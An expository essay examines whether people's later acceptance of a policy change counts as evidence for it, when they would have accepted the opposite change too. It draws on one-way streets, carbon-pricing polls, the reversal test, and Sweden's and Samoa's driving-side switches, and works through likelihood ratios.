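# Would the opposite change have been accepted too? Testing later acceptance as evidence

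## The appeal to later acceptance and the objection from the opposite change

People often come to accept a change that they opposed when someone else made it for them, and supporters of the change then cite this acceptance as a sign that it was right. According to the symmetry objection, acceptance of a change is no evidence for it if the same people would equally have accepted the opposite change, meaning the alternative the decision-maker could have chosen instead. Philosophers have discussed versions of this objection mainly for decisions parents make for their children, but it applies just as much to opinion polls about tolls, taxes and other public policies.

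Suppose a town council turns a two-way street into a one-way street running north. Residents object because many of them will have to drive around the block to get home, and shopkeepers expect to lose passing trade. A year later, the council runs a survey, finds that most residents now accept the change, and announces that this proves it was right. But the council could have made the street one-way southbound at the same cost. If residents would have accepted that just as well, it is hard to see how the survey could be evidence that north was the better choice.

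In practice, appeals to later acceptance usually appear alongside other evidence. Kessler (2026), in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, looked back on the first 600 days of New York's toll on car trips into central Manhattan. Opponents had predicted that businesses would flee. Kessler replied that polling on the toll had flipped almost immediately, that traffic in the toll zone was moving 11% faster, and that collisions had fallen. The symmetry objection applies to the polling but not to the traffic figures, since cars do not speed up because people have got used to a toll.

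### What "acceptance" can mean

A resident who "accepts" the northbound street may hold any of several attitudes, and they support different conclusions. At a minimum, the resident has stopped objecting. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, defines this attitude fairly precisely, saying that a person does not mind what someone did if the person gives up any claim to compensation for it. Chwang's example is a graduate student who cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but did not mind, and said so. Chwang also distinguishes not minding from having no attitude at all. Counting complaints to the town hall would not separate residents who have forgiven the council from those who have simply forgotten about the street.

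Approval goes further, because a resident who approves has a favourable view of the street as it now is, perhaps because it is quieter. The resident can approve without comparing it to the old two-way street, and might still like the old street better. Preferring the new street is therefore a separate attitude. The natural test for it is whether the resident would vote against changing the street back.

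Endorsement is a judgment about the decision itself. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) illustrates the difference with a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The grown child may be happy with the money and still think the parent was wrong to take the risk. Similarly, a resident who learned that the council had picked the direction by tossing a coin could enjoy the quiet street and still condemn the procedure.

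These attitudes do not quite form a scale on which each includes the ones below it. Chwang discusses a traveller whom a gang knocks unconscious, so that he misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller much prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise. He may still want the gang to pay damages, which means that he has not dropped his objection to what they did.

Most opinion polls ask whether people support or oppose a policy, or whether they find it acceptable. The answers measure approval of the policy in force, or something between approval and tolerance, and they are sensitive to wording. *Acceptance and Support of the Australian Carbon Policy* (Dreyer and Walker, 2013) reports a survey of 616 Australian adults in November 2012, four months after the government began charging large industrial emitters for their carbon emissions. When asked how acceptable they found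 the policy, 43% called it acceptable, 36% called it unacceptable and 21% chose neither. When asked whether they supported it, yes or no, 47% said yes and 53% said no. A politician could have accurately cited this survey to claim either that more Australians accepted the policy than rejected it or that most did not support it.

Dreyer and Walker explain the gap by treating acceptance as a passive attitude and support as an active one, which includes some intention to act. They concede that the format of the questions could also explain it, because only the question about acceptability had a middle option. The format probably mattered a good deal, since 88 of the 132 people who chose the middle option answered no when they had to say whether they supported the policy.

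A follow-up study, *Australians' views on carbon pricing before and after the 2013 federal election* (Dreyer, Walker and colleagues, 2015), put both sets of questions on similar scales. It found that 92% of those who supported the carbon policy also accepted it, while only 72% of those who accepted it also supported it. The difference is therefore not due to a missing middle option. Part of it does follow from the definitions, because "support" included willingness to bear some of the policy's costs and to speak up for it. The study's four questions about acceptance correspond closely to the attitudes described above.

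| Attitude | What a resident of the one-way street might think | Closest question in the 2015 Australian survey |
|---|---|---|
| No longer objecting | "I don't mind it." | How acceptable is the policy? |
| Approving | "It's a good arrangement." | Are you for or against the policy? |
| Preferring the new state to the old | "Don't change it back." | Do you prefer the policy to having no carbon policy? |
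| Endorsing the decision | "The council was right to do it." | Do you agree with the policy's implementation? |

The researchers averaged the four answers into a single score, which was statistically reasonable because the answers agreed very closely (a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum). But philosophers can distinguish tolerating a policy from endorsing the decision to adopt it, whereas respondents who like a policy seem to say yes to every question. A poll that appears to measure endorsement may therefore only measure general favour. Studies outside Australia have similar problems. Kyselá, Ščasný and Zvěřinová (2019), in *Analysing attitudes to climate change mitigation policies*, reviewed 118 studies and found the concepts so vague that it was often unclear what the researchers had measured.

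None of the four questions mentions a rival policy. The only comparison is with having no carbon policy, which in the street case corresponds to restoring two-way traffic. Dreyer, Walker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue that researchers should evaluate acceptance of a policy alongside competing options, but explain that they could not do so because the details of the opposition's alternative, the Direct Action Plan, were still unknown when they ran the survey. Asking about it would have shown only which policy people preferred at the time. The symmetry objection depends on how people would have felt about the alternative after living under it, which is harder to find out.

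### Why later acceptance looks like evidence

The case for taking later acceptance seriously is that people have by then experienced the change. Beforehand, residents of the one-way street could only guess how many minutes the detour would add and whether the shops would suffer. A year later they know, and it seems reasonable to give more weight to their informed opinion than to their guess. John Stuart Mill held that we should presume in favour of a person's judgment about their own interests only where it is "grounded on actual, and especially on present, personal experience". Some politicians plan on this basis. According to Harvard's *Congestion Charging in Stockholm* (2020), the city's mayor timed a referendum on the congestion charge so that people would vote after experiencing it.

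Approval from former opponents is also persuasive. Someone who wrote an angry letter to the council has a reason to keep finding fault with the new street, if only to avoid admitting a mistake. If that person later comes to approve of it, the facts seem to have forced the change of mind.

The classic philosophical appeal to later acceptance is in Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism*, about when it is permissible to restrict people's liberty for their own good. Children are the easy case. Because they lack some of the capacities that rational decisions require, a parent may, and sometimes must, stop them from doing what they want. But Dworkin does not think that parents may impose whatever they like. He describes parental restriction as a "wager by the parent" that the child will later recognize its wisdom. The consent that matters is "future-oriented consent", which concerns what the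 child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

Dworkin introduces the idea as a moral limitation on parental power. Read strictly, this makes expected acceptance a requirement for parents but leaves open whether it is enough. He is also wary of extending the idea to adults. Some philosophers had argued that coercing irrational adults merely gives effect to what they "really" want, and Dworkin sees no gain in disguising coercion as this. For adults he asks instead which restrictions fully rational people would agree to in advance, much as they might take out insurance. Yet he returns to later judgment when he discusses seat belts. On his account, saying that a driver overrates the inconvenience of fastening the belt partly means that, after a serious accident, the driver would look back and admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad.

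Dworkin never developed the suggestion, but Rosemary Carter did in 1977 and drew heavy criticism. Chwang reports that by 2009 most philosophers regarded the idea as dead. Howard later restated it as an explicit principle to test it. On this version, if I can predict that you will reasonably endorse my decision in the future, it is permissible for me to make it for you now. This makes the prediction sufficient for permissibility, which Dworkin's wording does not require.

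Later acceptance might serve as consent or as evidence, and the symmetry objection threatens only its use as evidence. On Chwang's view, if a person does not mind an intervention afterwards, this can make it permissible for the same reason that agreeing beforehand can. Ordinary consent remains valid even if the person would also have agreed to something else. A patient who would have been equally willing to have either of two operations has still consented to the one the surgeon performed. If Chwang is right that later consent works like prior consent, the same should hold for later consent. The council in the street case instead treats the survey as evidence that northbound was a good choice. Acceptance is evidence of this only if it would have been less likely had the choice been a bad one.

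### The objection in four steps

Applied to acceptance as evidence, the objection runs as follows.

1. People accept the change.
2. They would equally have accepted the opposite change.
3. An observation that we should expect whichever option is better cannot favour either option.
4. So people's acceptance of the change is no evidence for it.

When the first two premises are both true, there is two-way acceptance, meaning that people would accept whichever of the two changes someone made. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, and Howard both discuss this pattern in personal choices, considering people who would be glad of whatever they, or their parents, had chosen.

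This conclusion does not imply that the council chose badly, and the council can still defend the northbound street with accident figures or journey times. The same reasoning applies to the council's critics. If residents were still angry after a year, but would have been just as angry about a southbound street, their anger would be no reason to think that south was the better direction.

The argument works only if "accept" means the same thing in the first two premises. If residents endorse the northbound scheme but would only have tolerated a southbound one, they would not *equally* have accepted the opposite. A poll that cannot distinguish endorsement from tolerance may hide this difference.

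Premise 2 is a factual claim, but nobody has observed whether it is true, because the town ran only one scheme and there are no residents to survey who spent a year with the other. People sometimes get used to a change, but those who raise the objection often treat the premise as obvious because they assume people get used to almost anything. A southbound street might have sent lorries past the school gate every morning, and residents might have hated it more each month. Geertje Schuitema, who studied attitudes to the Stockholm charge, says in the University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period* that a trial with no visible benefit would probably reduce acceptance. If she is right, people do not always come to accept a change they live with, so anyone who relies on premise 2 needs to estimate how people would have responded to the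 alternative.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute in simple cases. A medical test that comes out positive for every patient cannot help a doctor find the sick ones. But premise 2 alone does not show that premise 3 applies. Premise 2 says that residents would also have accepted a southbound street, while premise 3 requires that they would have been just as likely to accept the northbound street if it had been the worse option. Suppose that residents reliably reject bad traffic schemes and that both of the council's schemes were good. Residents would have accepted either one, as premise 2 says. Their acceptance would still be a reason to believe that the northbound scheme was not a bad one, even though it could not show that north was better than south.

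## Which change counts as the opposite

The obvious opposite of the northbound street is a southbound one, but few policies have such a clear opposite. Even for the street, a critic who says that residents would have accepted "the opposite" could mean any of four things, and residents might accept some of them but not others. Australia's 2012 charge on carbon emissions shows how much the four can differ.

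| What "the opposite" might mean | One-way street | Australian carbon policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving things as they were | The street stays two-way | No charge on emissions |
| Undoing the change later | The council restores two-way traffic after a year | Parliament repeals the charge after companies have adjusted to it |
| Moving equally far in the other direction | The street runs south | A subsidy for each tonne emitted, as large as the charge |
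| Adopting a rival option | The street stays two-way but gets speed bumps | The opposition's plan to pay companies for cutting emissions |

When supporters claim that the change was better than doing nothing, the relevant comparison is leaving things as they were. If residents would have been just as content with two-way traffic a year later, their contentment with the northbound street does not support that claim. A survey conducted before the change cannot show how they would have felt, because the two-way street might have become busier and residents who were happy with it one year could have been fed up with it by the next. Any calculation of what acceptance proves therefore needs a no-change arm, an estimate of how people would have felt if nobody had changed anything.

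Undoing the change starts from a different situation, because by the time the council restores two-way traffic, delivery drivers have learned new routes and some residents have chosen their parking spots to suit. The council could not have chosen this instead of the original change, but it is still a useful comparison because such reversals sometimes happen, as when Australia repealed its carbon charge in 2014. If residents accept the return of two-way traffic as readily as they accepted its removal, their attitude seems to follow whatever the council did last. If they resist, we learn less, because they may have discovered real advantages in the northbound street or may simply not want another upheaval.

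The comparison can be too easy if "opposite" means moving equally far in the other direction, which seems to be its most literal meaning. Few Australians would have accepted a subsidy for pollution. This suggests that they would not accept just anything, but it does not show that a carbon charge was better than no policy, let alone better than other ways of cutting emissions. "Equally far" also requires a scale, such as dollars per tonne for the carbon charge. Even then, the two changes may differ in more than direction, as when one scheme sends lorries north and another sends them south, but only the southern route passes a school.

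Politicians choose between rival options more often than between a policy and its exact opposite, so comparing the policy with a rival is usually the most informative test. But there are many rivals, and people might have accepted some and not others. Residents might have accepted speed bumps, for example, but not a complete closure to cars. A critic who looks hard enough will probably find an alternative that people would have accepted, but finding one only weakens the case for preferring the policy to that alternative.

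The right comparison therefore depends on what supporters want the acceptance to prove. We should ask whether people would also have accepted a southbound street if the council claims to have chosen the right direction, but not if it claims only to have improved on the old layout.

### Making the comparison fair

Even when the alternative is well specified, people may respond differently to two changes for reasons unrelated to their merits. Suppose the council introduced northbound traffic after public hearings, while the southbound scheme would have come from a property developer with friends in the planning office. Residents might accept the northbound street and resent the southbound one without caring about direction. In a fair comparison, the same council would make either change, with equal publicity. Publicity matters because people cannot object to a change they have not noticed,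 and a long information campaign can win over people who would otherwise have complained.

The council would also have to enforce both schemes equally strictly. If it backed only one with cameras and heavy fines, residents might keep quiet about that one because they were resigned or afraid. The surveys would have to come equally long after each change, because after one month drivers are still missing their turnings, and after five years people barely remember the old street. The same people would also have to answer both surveys, since we would learn little by comparing shopkeepers' views of northbound traffic with commuters' views of southbound traffic.

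This last condition is hard to meet when the change affects who is there to answer. Suppose 200 adults live on the street, and 120 of them accept the northbound scheme while 80 object. Over the next year, 50 of the objectors move away, and 50 newcomers who like the street as it is take their homes. A survey will find that 170 of the 200 residents, or 85%, accept the scheme, although nobody has changed their mind. The council could avoid this by listing the residents before the change and following all of them, including those who leave. If it cannot find those who left, it can count them as objectors, which gives a minimum acceptance rate of 60%.

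The southbound scheme might have driven out a different group if, say, northbound traffic ruins the shops at one end of the street and southbound traffic would have ruined those at the other. A survey of the surviving shopkeepers would then appear to show two-way acceptance, but the symmetry objection requires that the *same* people would have accepted both changes. Governments that jail or frighten their critics create a similar illusion. In the extreme case, a decision determines who will ever exist, as when parents choose between embryos, and no single person could have lived with both outcomes.

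### The reversal test

Philosophers have also used opposite changes to examine objections to a change that has not yet happened. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) try to detect status quo bias, the error of judging an option better because it is already in force. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence. They test the view, held by some people, that its overall consequences would be bad because, for example, smarter people might get bored more quickly or invent more destructive weapons.

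1. Someone judges that raising a certain parameter, in this case intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. We ask whether lowering the same parameter would have good consequences.
3. If the person thinks that this would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level cannot be improved on in either direction.
4. If they cannot explain it, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

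A person who rejects both changes is treating the present level as a local optimum, a point from which a small move either way makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values usually has few such points, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one. The test therefore shifts the burden of proof to that person, though it does not prove that they are biased.

Someone can meet this burden in several ways. Evolution may have fixed a value near its optimum, as it probably did with the ratio of heart size to body size. The costs of switching may exceed the benefits, which could justify the United States in keeping its customary units even if the metric system is better. A change may risk large losses for small gains. Or someone may hold that we have no moral reason to create people merely because their lives would be better than ours. Bostrom and Ord argue that none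 of these replies defeats the case for enhancing intelligence. They are more sympathetic to keeping average height as it is, since making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require adapting clothes, buildings and vehicles.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with switching costs in particular. In their example, a poison has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most of us would take the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord think it would clearly be absurd for people to poison the water themselves to prevent this. If we are content to let intelligence rise in this case,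 we have a strong reason to think it would also have been good to raise it if there had never been any poison.

The story works because "the status quo" can mean either the current level of intelligence, which people preserve by taking the therapy, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which people preserve by leaving the water alone. Someone who favours the status quo in both senses will accept higher intelligence. If the burdens or risks of switching were a decisive objection to this, they should already have given people a reason to restore the poison.

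Bostrom and Ord use the reversal test to check whether bias explains people's present objections to a change. We use the symmetry test to check whether people who have lived with a change would have felt the same about the alternative. The reversal test therefore challenges opponents of a change, while the symmetry test challenges supporters who cite its later popularity. The same tendency could cause both problems, since residents who favour whatever is in force might reject both one-way schemes in advance and then come to accept whichever one the council introduced.

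One study that Bostrom and Ord cite comes close to showing this. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the other group's service. The groups may have differed in other ways, though, such as how well they had prepared for power cuts.

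Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test asks readers today to judge an imaginary case in which, at one stage, people have lived with an intervention for years, so it doesn't measure later acceptance. Bostrom and Ord consider whether the people in the story might have got used to the idea of the therapy, and conclude that this is unlikely to make much difference. But for the symmetry test, getting used to a change is one of the main effects we need to estimate.

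### Is favouring the status quo always a mistake?

Critics of the reversal test have questioned both its scope and its assumption that a preference for the status quo needs further justification. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord themselves mention that two changes can be opposites in one respect but not in another, a limit that also matters for the symmetry test. Raising and lowering the abilities of a person with average welfare are opposite changes in ability, but both make society less equal.

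*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. It draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even if we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, Job loses his children and later has ten more, but this does not mean he should be glad of the exchange. Similarly, someone could oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence because either would damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, since the reasons for enhancement might still be stronger.

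If Nebel is right, people who would have come to accept either change need not be making a mistake. Residents of a northbound street may come to value the life that has grown up around it, just as residents of a southbound street would have valued theirs. This would give them a reason to keep the direction they have, but it would not show that the council chose the better one, because that life did not exist when the council chose.

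### Sweden's change of driving side

Which side of the road people drive on is close to a pure convention. Either side works as long as everyone uses the same one, so we might expect people to accept either. Sweden switched from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, twelve years after voters had rejected the idea in an advisory referendum. In that vote, 82.9% of valid ballots were for staying on the left, 15.5% were for moving to the right and 1.6% were blank, according to the Swedish government's official report (Kungl. Maj:t, 1955). Parliament nevertheless voted for the switch in 1963, by almost six to one.

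Opinion was very different after the switch. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, Baldwin, an American highway official, reports a poll taken nearly two months later in which 57% of people favoured the change and 20% opposed it. Baldwin suggests this might be mere "acceptance of the inevitable" but still considers it a major shift.

We should be careful about comparing the two figures. Only about 53% of eligible voters cast a valid ballot in 1955, so those who voted to stay on the left made up about 44% of the electorate and those who voted to switch about 8%. The later poll covered the whole population, including people who had not voted in 1955 or had been too young to. Many had also had twelve years to change their minds, and the poll cannot show how much of the shift came after the switch.

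The poll also measured attitudes to more than the driving side. Baldwin describes lower speed limits, stricter rules on giving way and, in Stockholm, a new traffic plan with more one-way streets. Fatal accidents were well below the usual rate in the first two months, which may have made the switch more popular, but the lower speed limits could explain much of the drop. The government also campaigned heavily, and nearly 150,000 volunteers helped at busy crossings in the first days.

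Still, most Swedish voters wanted to drive on the left when that was the rule, and most Swedes approved of driving on the right soon after that became the rule. We would expect roughly this if they were willing to accept either side. The poll is some evidence that the switch did not go badly, since a wave of fatal crashes would presumably have made it unpopular, but it is weak evidence that right was the better side. Parliament had other reasons for the switch, including rapidly growing traffic across the borders with countries that drove on the right. Also, most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right because the driver sits nearer the middle of the road and can see better when overtaking.

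Samoa made the opposite change in 2009, moving from the right to the left. People held huge protest marches before the switch, and the Taipei Times (2009) reported that more than a sixth of the population had signed a petition against it. Bus owners were angry about having to build new doors so that passengers would not step out into the middle of the road. The government went ahead anyway. *10 years since the Samoan road switch* (2019), published by the Australian road research organisation ARRB, described the switch as a success, though ARRB had reviewed the plans for the government. Samoans still drive on the left, but without opinion figures we can say only that they seem to have stopped objecting.

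Sweden and Samoa switched to opposite sides of the road, but both moved into line with countries that mattered to them. Sweden joined its neighbours on the European mainland, and RNZ's *Samoa's drivers keep left under new road rules* (2009) explains that Samoa wanted to align itself with New Zealand and Australia. The opposite change for Sweden would have been to start on the right, like its neighbours, and switch to the left. Swedes might have found that much harder to accept, because it would have made border crossings more difficult.

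The cost of switching is another complication. The change cost Sweden about $120 million, so if Swedes had refused in 1968 to switch back, they might only have wanted to avoid paying twice. Nebel avoids this by imagining a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right at no cost and give drivers vivid memories of having always driven there. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left merely because it is the current side. To find out whether people regard the two sides as equally acceptable, we would have to ask about a costless switch like this one.

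### Abolishing and reintroducing slavery

A law that abolishes slavery and a law that reintroduces it are formally as clear a pair of opposites as driving on the left and driving on the right, but the people most affected would not accept both. When France restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, eight years after abolishing it, French troops had to defeat an armed revolt. The symmetry objection therefore fails here, and freed people's acceptance of abolition is good evidence in favour of abolition.

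Slaveholders punished resistance with whipping, sale or death, so the fact that slavery lasted for centuries, often without open revolt, does not show that enslaved people had even stopped objecting to it, let alone accepted it. A fair comparison would require the same degree of force on both sides, which is impossible here. A government may need force to make slaveholders release people, but not to keep freed people from returning to slavery, whereas slaveholders need force or the threat of it for as long as slavery lasts. Nebel's defence of the status quo does not support the slaveholders' case either, because it concerns preserving valuable things, and Nebel notes that keeping an unjust status quo preserves something bad.

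The result depends on whom we ask. Many free citizens of slave societies tolerated slavery, and many of their descendants are glad that it ended, so a pollster who surveyed only free citizens might have found close to two-way acceptance. Reintroducing slavery would make this mistake easy to repeat, because the people it enslaved could no longer vote or answer a survey honestly. A later poll of everyone still free to speak could find broad acceptance, much as the survey of the one-way street did after 50 of its objectors had moved away.

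## How much evidence acceptance carries when the opposite would be accepted too

Even after a fair comparison, it is not obvious how much acceptance of the northbound street should change our view of which direction is better. A standard measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states the underlying rule that evidence favours a hypothesis over a rival if and only if the hypothesis makes it more probable than the rival does. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

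In the street case, the two hypotheses are that northbound is the better direction and that southbound is. Let p be the probability that residents accept the direction in force if it is the better one, and let q, the false acceptance rate, be the probability that they accept it if it is the worse one. If all we know is that residents accept the northbound street, the likelihood ratio in favour of northbound is p divided by q.

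Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, whichever direction the council chooses. Nobody has measured p or q, so these numbers are illustrative, like all the others about the street. It makes sense for p to be below 1, since residents might reject a good scheme that opened just before a month of roadworks. And q could be well above 0 if people tend to get used to changes.

### Three results for the one-way street

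Suppose we start out thinking each direction is equally likely to be better, so the odds are 1 to 1. To account for new evidence, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. If we learn that residents accept the northbound street and know nothing about how they would have received a southbound one, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 3 to 2, so the probability that northbound is better rises from 50% to 60%.

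Suppose we also learn that residents would have accepted a southbound street. The probability that they would accept both is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if northbound is better and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if southbound is better. The ratio is 1, so the probability that northbound is better returns to 50%.

If residents would have rejected a southbound street, their acceptance of the northbound one is much stronger evidence that northbound is better. The probability of this combination is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if northbound is better, but only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 if southbound is. The ratio is 6, so starting from even odds, northbound is about 86% likely to be better.

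| What residents would accept | Probability if northbound is better | Probability if southbound is better | Likelihood ratio for northbound | Resulting probability that northbound is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 | 50% |
| Only northbound | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 | 86% |
| Only southbound | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1/6 | 14% |
| Neither direction | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 50% |

The 60% we get from the survey alone is a weighted average of 50% and 86%. With these numbers, if residents accept the northbound street, there is a 72% chance that they would have accepted a southbound one too, in which case the probability that northbound is better is 50%. There is a 28% chance that they would not have, in which case it is 86%. The survey is evidence only because residents might have rejected a southbound street, and a critic can weaken that evidence without ruling the possibility out.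 If the critic persuades us that there is a 90% chance that residents would have accepted a southbound street, the probability that northbound is better falls to about 54%.

A ratio of 1 returns us to what we believed before the survey, which need not be 50%. If traffic engineers had already convinced us that northbound was 75% likely to be better, the survey would raise this to 82%, and learning that residents would have accepted either direction would bring it back to 75%.

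Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two acceptances are independent once we know which direction is better. This is doubtful, because an easygoing town might accept both schemes and a quarrelsome one neither. The ratio of 1 for two-way acceptance doesn't need this assumption, as the next few paragraphs explain, but the ratio of 6 does. If p and q stay the same and the two acceptances tend to go together, the ratio is higher than 6, because a town that accepts most things must have had some reason to reject the southbound street. If they tend to exclude each other, the ratio is lower, though with these numbers it cannot fall below 4.

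### Why the options have to be interchangeable

To work out the likelihood ratio, we need to know how residents would have responded to a *northbound* street if it had been the worse option, perhaps because it blocked the entrance to a hospital. The critics' claim that residents would also have accepted a southbound street is not enough by itself to establish this.

The critics' claim gives us the likelihood ratio if the two options are interchangeable, meaning that every true statement about probabilities would stay true if we swapped "northbound" and "southbound". For instance, residents would have to be just as likely to accept a northbound street when northbound is worse as a southbound street when southbound is worse. The probability that they would accept both must then be the same whichever direction is better. The ratio for two-way acceptance is therefore exactly 1 for any values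 of p and q, whether or not the two acceptances are independent.

But suppose residents would find it harder to notice what was wrong with a bad northbound scheme. It might slowly make the air dirtier, say, whereas a bad southbound scheme would send lorries past the school gate. Let p still be 0.9 for both directions, but let q be 0.8 for northbound and 0.4 for southbound. Assuming the acceptances are independent, the probability that residents would accept both is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if northbound is better and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if southbound is better. The ratio is 0.5, so two-way acceptance lowers the probability that northbound is better to 33% and is now evidence that the council chose the wrong direction.

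This happens because acceptance of each scheme is evidence for that scheme, but the evidence for northbound is weaker. Acceptance of the northbound street favours northbound by a ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, because residents would probably have accepted it anyway. Acceptance of a southbound street would favour southbound by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. Dividing 1.125 by 2.25 gives the ratio of 0.5. If we swapped the two false acceptance rates, acceptance of both schemes would favour northbound by a ratio of 2, and the council could cite it as modest support for its decision.

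Real policies are seldom interchangeable. A charge on carbon emissions can raise electricity bills, while paying companies to cut emissions uses general tax revenue, which voters are less likely to notice. If voters would therefore reject a bad charge more readily than a bad payment scheme, their acceptance of both would be some evidence for the charge. But high bills could also turn voters against a good charge, which would lower both p (the chance that voters accept a good policy) and q (the chance that they accept a bad one). To know which policy is favoured by acceptance of both, we would need to compare the ratio of p to q for each.

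### When support differs in degree

So far, the town has either accepted a scheme or rejected it, but surveys produce percentages. Suppose that 70% of residents prefer northbound to southbound when the street runs north, but that if it ran south, 40% would prefer northbound and the other 60% southbound. A majority would support whichever scheme was in force, so a journalist could fairly describe this as two-way acceptance. But the two schemes would not be equally accepted, because 70% support northbound when it is in force and only 60% would support southbound.

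The midpoint between 70% and 40% is 55%. If being in force helps each direction equally, an estimated 55% of residents would prefer northbound if neither direction had that advantage. The status quo effect is then 15 points, which raises support for northbound to 70% when the street runs north and lowers it to 40% when it runs south. Removing the effect leaves a five-point lean towards northbound, which could easily be due to sampling error in a small survey.

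The result depends heavily on the assumption that being in force adds as much support to one scheme as to the other. Suppose instead that it added 25 points to the northbound scheme, perhaps because the council planted trees along with it, but only 5 points to the southbound scheme. In a neutral setting, 45% of residents would then prefer northbound, so residents would lean towards southbound. The survey figures of 70% and 40% fit either assumption equally well.

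Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much we can learn without assuming an equal push. They study choices that depend on a feature of the situation that should not matter, such as which option people get if they do nothing. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.

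Goldin and Reck assume that a default can only push people towards choosing it. The 40% who opt in would then allow the use of their data under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. The remaining 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% whose choice does not depend on the default, 53% want to allow the company to use their data. Among all customers, the share could be anything from 40% to 65%, because we cannot tell from the figures what the 25% want.

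By the same reasoning, 40% of the street's residents prefer northbound whichever way the street runs, 30% always prefer southbound, and 30% side with whichever direction is in force. We get the midpoint of 55% by splitting that last 30% evenly between the two directions. If we assume instead that they lean the same way as residents with firm views, the estimate rises to 57%. Without any assumption about them, we can say only that the share who prefer northbound is between 40% and 70%. Northbound keeps its majority as long as more than a third of these residents would choose it in a neutral setting.

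Goldin and Reck point out that averaging across two settings pulls the result towards 50%. In their example, the wording of a referendum question sways some voters. If half the voters get each wording, the average will be closer to 50% than the vote among people the wording doesn't affect, so a proposal that needs a supermajority could fail. Ignoring the people who are easily swayed doesn't solve the problem, because they may want different things from the others. In data on a workplace pension plan with two different defaults, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to join.

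Their method also requires that the default not affect which option people actually prefer. They contrast this with someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, where there is no inconsistency to correct because the season changes what the person wants. Living on a street for a year may be more like a change of season than a change of default. A resident who has found a good parking spot under the northbound scheme has a reason to prefer it, and would have had a different reason to prefer southbound if that scheme had come first. In that case, the 70% and the 40% may both be accurate, and the midpoint describes a neutral situation that no resident has been in.

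The midpoint may also reflect prejudice. Some residents might favour northbound because a southbound street would bring in drivers they look down on from a poorer district. This prejudice would raise support for northbound whichever scheme was in force, so averaging would not remove its effect. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which treats a choice that people make under both defaults as their true preference. In their example, people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Some would be better off waiting but are so impatient that they take the smaller payment whichever option is the default, and the method would wrongly count that as their true preference.

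### Better than before, or merely tolerable

Suppose the lean disappears and residents would accept both schemes equally. This would not prove that the schemes are equally good, as Howard argues about personal choices. It also would not prove that the council wasted its money, because both one-way schemes might be much better than the old two-way street. To find out whether they are, we need the no-change arm, in which the street stays two-way.

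Drug researchers face the same problem when they compare a new treatment with an established one. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance on clinical trials that the two treatments will also look similar if neither works in the trial. It suggests adding a third group that receives a placebo. If the established treatment beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effective treatment, and researchers can take the similarity between the two treatments more seriously.

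Suppose 80% of residents would be content with each one-way scheme after a year, but only 50% would be content with an unchanged two-way street. The survey can evidently detect some differences between street layouts, and both schemes were probably improvements. If 80% would be content in all three cases, the layouts could be about equally good, or residents could get used to whatever they have. For trials without a placebo, the FDA advises checking whether similar past trials regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones. A council could similarly check whether earlier surveys had found lasting opposition to schemes that increased accidents.

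However, a no-change arm is weaker than a placebo because residents know whether their street has changed. It is closer to a trial in which some patients knowingly receive no treatment. According to the FDA, that design is suitable only when researchers can be reasonably confident that outcomes are objective and that expectations won't influence them. Contentment with a street is subjective, and expectations can influence it. Some of the 30-point difference might come from residents who were pleased that the council had finally done something.

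Showing that a change is tolerable takes less evidence than showing that it is an improvement. Suppose residents have a 90% chance of accepting a tolerable scheme and a 20% chance of accepting an intolerable one. Their acceptance of the northbound street is then 4.5 times as likely if the scheme is tolerable as if it is not, which raises a 50% probability that it is tolerable to 82%. Learning that they would also have accepted a southbound street does not cancel this evidence, because both schemes can be tolerable. It would be worrying only if we had independent reasons to think that a southbound street would have been intolerable, because we would then have to suspect that residents accept intolerable schemes more than 20% of the time.

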